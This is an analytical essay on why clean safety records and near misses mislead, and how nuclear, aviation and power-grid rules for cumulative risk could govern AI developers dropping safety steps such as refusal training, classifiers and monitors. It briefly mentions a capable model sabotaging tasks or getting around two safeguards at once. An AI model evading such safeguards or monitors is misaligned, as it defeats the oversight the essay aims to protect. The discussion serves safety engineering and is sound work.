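A manager might think a new model is equally likely to be good, causing harm in 0.1% of dangerous cases, or bad, causing harm in 5%. After 20 dangerous cases without harm, she should put the chance that it is good at about 73%, and after 100 at more than 99%. But if the bad version would cause harm in only 1% of cases, she should be only about 71% confident after 100 cases without harm. A short record without harm can therefore make it unlikely that a model is very unsafe while leaving a substantial chance that it is moderately unsafe.

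Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A system that fails at rate p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean trials is about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time, so the record just about rules that rate out. But a system that fails 0.5% of the time would pass them all about 22% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would pass them all about 74% of the time. Even those rates may be far too high for a failure that could kill many people. The 24 shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last one were compatible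 with a loss rate of up to about 12%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. Three hundred rewordings of one request count as far fewer than 300 independent trials. Once a developer retrains a model, the old count no longer fully applies. Each trial must also give the failure a real chance to occur. A million everyday conversations show little about whether a model would help someone build a weapon if almost nobody asked it to.

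Redundancy can make a clean record look more informative than it is. Suppose a company sends a model 300 dangerous requests. The model refuses 270 of them, a classifier blocks the harmful answers to the other 30, and no harm follows. For the two safeguards together, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. But the classifier has been tested on only 30 harmful answers, because the model refused the other requests, so the upper limit on the classifier's miss rate is about 10%.

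If the company then drops refusal training because of the 300 clean cases, only 30 of them are evidence about the remaining safeguard, the classifier. Those 30 requests may have been unusually difficult, so the classifier might do better on the rest, but the company hasn't tested that.

### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. They hypothesised that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards.

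They distinguished the risk that people feel from the risk that the statistics imply. The two can easily differ when the odds are already well known. If long records show that a certain kind of storm damages 30% of the houses in a town, a typical house has about a 34% chance of surviving three such storms undamaged. The owner may feel safer after the third storm, but unless the house is sturdier than its neighbours, three storms without damage give little reason to revise a figure based on hundreds of houses.

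Dillon and Tinsley tested their idea with a simulated space mission. Participants chose each day's operations using estimates of damage to the vehicle's wheels, and the students among them received payoffs. In one experiment, both groups saw data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses, so the researchers could compare the groups' choices to see what difference it made.

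AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, calls the research on how people judge near misses "unequivocal". Its paper *Interpreting Near Misses* says that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming, and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings before anything bad has happened. This supports the direction of the effect that Dillon and Tinsley proposed, but it doesn't establish how much extra risk people accept, which could vary widely with the hazard and what they stand to gain.

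If people count a near miss as a success, we would also expect them to think well of a manager whose project escaped failure by luck, even if they would have called the same decisions reckless had the project failed. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* retested a finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical people consider a decision. The preregistered main analysis did not confirm it. The experiment tested judgments of ethics, so it leaves open whether luck affects how people judge a manager's competence.

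### The same escape, read two ways

A near miss can make people complacent or prompt them to act. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tried to explain when each happens. Their scenarios included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. They counted an event as a near miss only if its good outcome depended on chance, so a disaster averted by a heroic last-minute effort didn't qualify.

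In the researchers' account, the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. One person may see a disaster that didn't occur, and another may see one that almost did. The paper's summary, which Schneier quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), reports that people who see a disaster that didn't occur underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions. AIHA explains the researchers' terms for the two interpretations. A near miss is "resilient" if people credit good work with preventing the accident, and "vulnerable" if they credit only luck.

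When an AI company's logs show that a classifier blocked a harmful answer, one engineer may conclude that the safeguards worked, and another that the model failed and only one safeguard was left. Both are correct, and how worried they should be depends on whether the classifier catches such answers reliably or caught this one by luck. A company that counts only harm that reaches customers will record a success in either case.

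Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, a Newswise press release about a related paper by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, describes studies of professional risk experts and the general public. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss involving flooding or a possible hurricane took less protective action when they faced a possible disaster.

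People also differ in how readily they see near misses as signs of vulnerability. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures this tendency. Scores predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario that contained a near miss. Two reviewers at the same company could therefore examine the same blocked answer and make opposite recommendations. A written rule that every such event counts as a failure of the first safeguard would make the decision depend less on temperament.

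None of these experiments involved AI developers. The participants mostly judged short scenarios or simulations, whereas engineers work on a model for months, discuss it with colleagues and can run more tests if they are unsure. Those differences could weaken the effect, because a colleague may point out that an escape was lucky. They could also strengthen it, since in Vaughan's account of NASA, discussion among colleagues helped make the damage seem normal.

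### When the standard slips a little at a time

The other part of the problem, which near-miss experiments don't test, is whether people accept a large change more readily when it arrives in small steps. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the most direct test, but its results are now in serious doubt. Bazerman no longer stands by the paper because a later attempt to repeat one of its studies failed.

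In the original experiments, participants saw pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount below it. They could approve or reject each estimate, but to approve one they had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates.

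In the first experiment, participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved. A random 10% of cases were checked, and participants lost $5 if the estimate was too far off. Someone who knowingly approved a bad $14 estimate would earn 56 cents and lose an average of 50 cents in penalties, gaining only 6 cents on average. The table shows how often participants approved the inflated estimates in each experiment.

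| Experiment | Participants | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, paid for approving | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| Second, paid for approving | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| Third, paid for approving | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| Third, fixed payment | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| Fourth, paid for correct judgements | 65 | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, participants also made their own estimates for the last four rounds and were paid only for accurate ones. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen the jump guessed $10.23. Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the gradual rise had changed what people believed, though not enough to make them believe $14 was right. If so, some participants may have been reasonably learning from other people's estimates but giving them too much weight, as a manager can do with a clean record.

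Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper in a statement dated February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe the origin of the data in their joint papers. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper and that it had not confirmed the original results. According to his entries, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and he never had access to the raw data.

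Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal* refers to substantial evidence that Gino committed academic fraud in a study used in a different paper, published in 2012, and notes that she denies wrongdoing. That dispute doesn't show anything was wrong with the 2009 data, but the failed replication and Bazerman's withdrawal are reason enough not to rely on the figures in the table.

Other studies have examined whether people's own conduct slips gradually, with conflicting results. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which people could cheat on worksheets and researchers used hidden code numbers to detect it. Participants cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew.

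In four experiments on bribery, *The road to bribery and corruption* (2017) found the reverse. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes one of them, in which 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding for work. Some could first invite a public official to a banquet and only later offer him a private holiday, which counted as severe bribery. Others could offer the holiday straight away, and their odds of doing so were 4.82 times as high. (Odds are not the same as probability. If 20% of the first group had offered the holiday, odds 4.82 times as high would mean about 55% of the second.)

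The bribery results may differ because a person who makes one large payment has to justify it only once, while a person who starts small has more chances to stop. The cheating and bribery experiments also examined people's own acts, whereas Gino and Bazerman studied people who approved the acts of others. Trimming a company's safeguards involves both kinds of decision, since an engineer proposes each cut and a manager approves it.

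Even a perfectly alert reviewer will pass a long series of small losses if they compare each change only with the current system, so the moving baseline doesn't depend on a quirk of human judgement. The problem is worse if reviewers also find gradual change harder to notice, but current experiments don't settle whether they do. The bribery results also raise the possibility that some companies would find it easier to cut several safeguards in one decision. That would be more dangerous at the time, but a test of the whole system would detect a single large change much more easily.

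## Rules that stop small removals from adding up

For decades, engineers who run nuclear plants, airliners and power grids have had to keep small losses of protection from adding up. Their industries have rules for this that don't depend on anyone noticing a gradual decline.

### Nuclear plants limit each change and the total

The American nuclear rule is Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). A plant owner who wants to relax a safety requirement first calculates how much the change would raise the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. The NRC then applies these limits:

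| Rise in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the request, usually without asking for the plant's total |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Doesn't normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, covers large releases of radioactive material that happen before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The NRC treats all these numbers as approximate and keeps some discretion.

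A limit on each change would not be enough, because a hundred changes that each added just under 1 in a million would together add almost 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore expects owners to track the cumulative effect. Ideally, the risk model for a new request already includes every earlier change. If it doesn't, the owner should list the missing changes, with the calculated effect of each and the arguments that justified it. An owner who proposes several changes at once should evaluate them separately and together.

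The owner must also show that the change preserves defence in depth, including redundancy and protection against common-cause failures. A low calculated risk isn't enough to show this, because a risk model leaves out failures that nobody has foreseen.

The worked example shows why both requirements are useful. Suppose a developer copies the nuclear proportions, capping the total harm rate at 1% and letting any one change add at most a tenth of that, 0.1 percentage points. When the bare model misbehaves in 2% of tests, dropping one of the three safeguards adds 0.018 points and is allowed. Dropping a second would add 0.18 points, which is over the limit, so the developer keeps two. If the next model misbehaves in 60% of tests, the two remaining safeguards keep the harm rate at 0.6%, still under the ceiling.

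If a model with no safeguards misbehaves in 0.1% of tests, even removing the last safeguard adds only 0.09 percentage points to the misbehavior rate. The developer can therefore remove all three safeguards without breaking either limit, and only a separate requirement to keep several layers would prevent this.

The NRC considered a looser policy that could, in theory, have let owners drop any measure that wasn't needed for adequate protection and that either did little to reduce overall risk or cost more than its benefits justified. A manager applies a similar rule when she weighs a step's cost against the result of a single-removal test. The NRC rejected the policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging in a mature industry, and both reasons apply at least as strongly to AI.

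### Gaps in the nuclear rule

Under the guide, the owner assesses defence in depth by comparing the proposed change with the plant as currently licensed. Each approved change alters the licence, so this baseline shifts over time. The ceiling on total risk is a more reliable reference point because it stays the same from one request to the next.

The guide also leaves out changes that owners may make without NRC approval. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the NRC endorsed an alternative method for evaluating these changes. The NRC also acknowledges that risk models can't yet assess the influence of organisational performance. The calculation could therefore miss the effect of a budget cut that weakens several safeguards at once.

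The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how the approach can fail. In late 2001 the NRC let the owner, FirstEnergy, postpone a crack inspection by about six weeks, after NRC staff had assessed the delay using the guide's principles. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The US Government Accountability Office later criticised the risk estimate behind the postponement.

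No American commercial reactor has suffered core damage since the NRC first issued the guide in 1998. But with roughly 100 reactors running for 28 years, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of core damage of about 1 in 900 per reactor per year. That is around ten times the NRC's ceiling, so the clean record is too short to show that plants meet it. There was also no core damage in the two decades before the guide, apart from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

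### Aircraft may fly with some equipment broken

An airliner can legally take off with certain items not working if its minimum equipment list allows it. AviationPros' *Minimum Equipment Lists* says that the early lists lacked objective analysis and common standards. By the mid-1960s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had taken central control and was publishing a master list for each type of large aeroplane. Airlines base their own lists on the master list, and under the FAA's *AC 120 125* each airline needs specific authorisation to use its list. A pilot may still insist on a repair before flying.

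Permission to fly with one item broken often depends on other items still working, and can also depend on the circumstances of the flight. doc.surf's *master minimum equipment list* gives the example of an Airbus A320, which may fly at night with one of its two landing lights out, provided the taxi and take-off lights work. With both out, it may fly only by day.

Even 100 items make 4,950 pairs, so no list could cover every combination of faults. The standard preamble to the FAA's master lists therefore requires operators to consider how multiple broken items affect one another and the crew's workload. This is the weakest part of the system because it relies on judgement at a busy moment.

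Two other features would suit AI development. Most permissions expire, typically after 3, 10 or 120 days depending on the item, so a temporary loss can't become the new standard unnoticed. Also, *ED Decision 2020/012/R* (2020), from the European regulator EASA, counts an item as inoperative if it doesn't consistently work within its approved limits. A developer using that definition would record a classifier with a loosened threshold as a lost safeguard, even if it was still running.

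Airlines rely on these lists every day, and crashes linked to a deferred repair are rare. But no comparable group of airlines operates without lists, so it's hard to say how much the lists contribute to that record. There have also been lapses. The FAA's *N 8900.625* (2022) describes a misapplication of the process for equipment that operators had added through design changes. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, warned in 2024 that a sizeable number of turbine pilots didn't know about a procedures document they must carry with the list.

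A worse failure came in 2008, when a Spanair jet crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 people. The crew had not extended the flaps, and the alarm meant to warn them did not sound. Earlier that day, mechanics had found a temperature probe heating on the ground, when it should have been off. They disconnected its heater and released the aircraft under its minimum equipment list. Spanish investigators thought one faulty relay might explain both the hot probe and the silent alarm, but they couldn't establish this. If it did, the heater fault that seemed safe to fly with was a symptom of a fault in the alarm, the last safeguard.

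### Power grids must survive the next loss

Under TPL-001, the planning standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), grid planners simulate the loss of each generator, line or transformer in turn. After each loss, the rest of the grid must stay within its limits, and customers may lose power only in narrow exceptions. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, where N is the number of elements in service.

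The planners then simulate a readjustment, such as raising one power station's output and lowering another's, and remove a second element. The grid must survive that too, although for some second losses the standard lets planners cut off a limited number of customers. When a line actually fails in daily operation, operators must likewise readjust the grid so that it could withstand another loss, and they have at most 30 minutes to correct the most serious violations.

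Lines fail regularly, often in storms, and most customers never notice. The best-known failure of the approach came on 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force found that after a high-voltage line failed in northern Ohio at 3.05 pm, the local grid could no longer withstand certain further losses. FirstEnergy's operators didn't realise this because their alarm software had stopped working, and they didn't readjust the grid adequately. Two more lines failed within 36 minutes. All three had touched overgrown trees, and a rule that considers one loss at a time doesn't account for such common-cause failures.

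NERC's rules were voluntary at the time, and Congress passed a law in 2005 to make them enforceable. Engineers still complain that N−1 treats very unlikely losses the same as likely ones, which can make it expensive. For AI safety steps, ignoring probability in this way is an advantage.

### Turning the rules into tests for model training

A developer can adapt these rules to decide when it may remove a safety step.

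The developer should first keep the original full recipe, including its data, code and settings, as a fixed baseline. Comparing every reduced recipe with it would expose the kind of drift that medical statisticians call bio-creep. When the developer moves to a larger base model, it needs to rerun the old recipe on the new base, at least on a small scale, rather than rely on a saved copy of last year's model. A comparison with that older model would mix the effect of the missing steps with the effect of greater capability.

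After each removal, the developer should retest the reduced recipe before considering another. The grid rule suggests a stricter test of whether the reduced recipe could lose any one remaining step and still keep harm within the ceiling. In the worked example where every case is dangerous, the full system of three safeguards passes this test with a ceiling of 1%, because losing any one of them raises the harm rate to exactly 1%. A system with two safeguards fails, because losing either raises the rate from 1% to 10%. The developer would therefore have to keep all three safeguards or improve the two it meant to keep.

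A grid operator can often restore a line within hours, but restoring a data filter may require months of new pretraining. A developer should therefore apply the test before it drops a step.

A developer should also test what each safety step achieves alone. If a failure is rare, the developer can create it, for example by feeding a classifier harmful answers from a model trained to produce them. Grid planners similarly simulate the loss of power lines that have never failed. If the classifier stops 90% of those harmful answers, the developer knows what protection it would lose by removing the classifier, even if the current model seldom writes such answers.

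A rise in capability should trigger new tests. OpenAI did a version of this in August 2026, while its largest training run was on hold, by using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. In December its leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

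It is hard to tell when a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI prefers to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer that waited for perplexity to change could therefore miss a jump in ability that made an old safeguard necessary again.

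Finally, the developer needs a record of every removal. The NRC expects plant owners to consider the original reason for each requirement before they change it, and to keep their analyses for the life of the plant. For a model, it would be most useful to record which other safeguards were in place during the test. If an engineer later proposed dropping refusal training, she could search for every earlier decision that had relied on it. Those decisions would need review before the training could be dropped.

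A record of past removals only helps if people use it, as NASA's O-ring paperwork showed. The developer could require someone to check that record before anyone approves a new removal.

### What it costs to test combinations

Eight safety ingredients, each present or absent, give 256 combinations and 28 pairs. The table assumes one training run per model at about $35,000, the cost of each 7-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining*.

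| Experiment | Models | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe and every single removal | 9 | $315,000 |
| Fractional factorial design, 16 runs | 16 | $560,000 |
| Full recipe, every single removal, each ingredient alone, and none | 18 | $630,000 |
| Full recipe, every single removal and every removal of a pair | 37 | $1.3 million |
| Fractional factorial design, 64 runs | 64 | $2.2 million |
| Every combination | 256 | $9.0 million |

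A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of ingredient combinations. With 16 runs, each ingredient is present in eight models and absent from eight, and its estimated effect is the difference between the two averages. Averaging reduces the effect of chance differences between training runs. If those differences are equally large for every recipe, the typical error is a little over a third of the error from comparing one model with another.

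The 16 runs can't show which ingredients overlap. Two ingredients interact when removing both has a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. The design combines the 28 possible interactions into seven groups of four and gives one figure for each group, so a large figure could come from any of the four pairs, and two opposite interactions could cancel. A 64-run design gives a separate figure for each pair.

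Suppose that all eight ingredients are fully redundant, so that the harm rate is 100% with none of them and zero with any. Removing just one ingredient from the full recipe then has no effect. One version of the 16-run design uses the full recipe, the empty recipe and 14 recipes with four ingredients each. For any given ingredient, the eight models without it include the empty-recipe model, so their average harm rate is 12.5%, while the eight models with it average zero. This design therefore attributes some harm reduction to every ingredient, although all the evidence comes from the empty-recipe model.

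Both fractional designs also assume that effects involving three or more ingredients are small. That assumption fails if three safeguards cover for one another. A developer with reason to suspect such a group should test it by removing all its members together.

For most developers, the best first step is probably the 18-model experiment, the quick redundancy check described earlier. Importance scores such as risk achievement worth can't replace it because, as the NRC warns, they don't cover combinations.

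Some steps also need no training run. If three of the eight steps are classifiers or monitors that an engineer can switch on and off, 32 trained models, costing about $1.1 million, are enough to test all 256 combinations. The developer would still have to run the safety tests on each combination. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why the developer should also test the exact recipe it plans to release.

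### Small models as stand-ins

Nobody is likely to train 16 frontier models for a safety experiment, so most of this work has to use small models. A small model may not be capable of the failure that a safety step is meant to prevent. For example, a model that can't carry out a long task can't sabotage one either, so any protection against sabotage will look useless in the experiment.

Scale can also change how the steps overlap. A larger model may learn from either refusal training or its pretraining data what a small model needed both to learn, in which case the small experiment understates the redundancy. The larger model may also find a way around two safeguards at once that a small model would never discover, in which case the experiment overstates the redundancy.

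A developer can partly check whether small-model results hold at larger sizes by repeating a few combinations of steps at two or three sizes and seeing whether the same steps matter and the same pairs overlap. If the pattern changes between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the developer has little reason to trust it at a much larger size. If the pattern is stable, the small-model results are more useful, but a new ability could still appear above the largest size tested. Small-model results are therefore better for choosing which removals to investigate than for approving them.

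### Would a safety case expose a lost backup?

A safety case brings the evidence together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he didn't know whether the plan would be enough, but that fully implementing it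 would go far beyond current practice.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. An argument limited to one stage could miss a backup lost at another, such as a filter that the company left out of pretraining.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now judges at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient. It relies more on isolating and monitoring the model during training, and more on the model's own alignment during deployment. A safety step that seems to do little at one stage may therefore be essential at the next.

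Judging protections in combination avoids the error of adding up single-removal results, but it may not reveal a lost backup. A system with one safeguard and a system with three can both meet the same limit while the hazard is rare, so a developer could honestly argue in a safety case that either one is acceptably safe. The safety case would need to state what each layer achieves alone and what would happen if it failed. It would also need to list changes since the previous version, because a reader who sees only the current one can't tell that there used to be three layers.

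Safety cases can also become a formality. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years.

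### When a developer may drop a step

The obvious objection to all these rules is that they preserve useless steps for ever. Almost any step might matter under some untested condition, so a cautious reviewer could always refuse to remove it. The recipe would become slow, expensive and full of steps that nobody understands. Some of those steps might even do harm, as the filter that kept only the safest text did in one training experiment.

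The nuclear rule doesn't work that way. The NRC states that it does not intend to prevent changes in how a plant achieves defence in depth, and it counts the reduction of unnecessary burdens among the benefits of its approach. It permits small increases in risk when the benefits are in proportion. A developer could similarly allow a removal under these conditions:

1. Someone has identified the failure that the step was meant to prevent.
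2. The step does little against that failure even when it works alone, or the remaining steps cover the same failure and don't share its weaknesses.
3. The reduced recipe stays within a fixed limit on total harm, in tests that provoke the failure.
4. The developer can restore the step before a more capable model needs it.

A step that makes the model less safe should be easier to remove. The developer still has to check the full recipe, because a step that is harmful in one combination can be useful in another. But the developer doesn't have to prove that a replacement exists.

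The burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes removing a step. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts it on the plant owner, who knows the plant best and benefits from the change. In an AI company, it would usually fall on the team that saves money or computing time by removing the step, and someone outside that team should judge the evidence. Removals that could do more harm should require more evidence. If testing a removal would cost more than keeping the step, it usually makes sense to keep it.

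If only removals had to be justified, the recipe could grow without limit, because adding a step would be much easier than removing one. American nuclear regulation limits additions too, since the NRC must generally justify new requirements before imposing them on existing plants. A developer could require evidence that each new safety step works on its own, and set a date to review the step. At the review, the developer should use current tests to decide whether to keep the step, and should not remove it automatically because nothing has gone wrong.

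The rules face the same cost pressure as the steps they protect. Retesting costs money, and after several years in which it finds nothing, a manager may decide that it is unnecessary too. An AI company can also repeal its own policy to save money, which a nuclear plant owner can't do with the NRC's rules. Outside enforcement would make that harder, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal for proof at each capability threshold leaves open how anyone would enforce it and what role governments would have.
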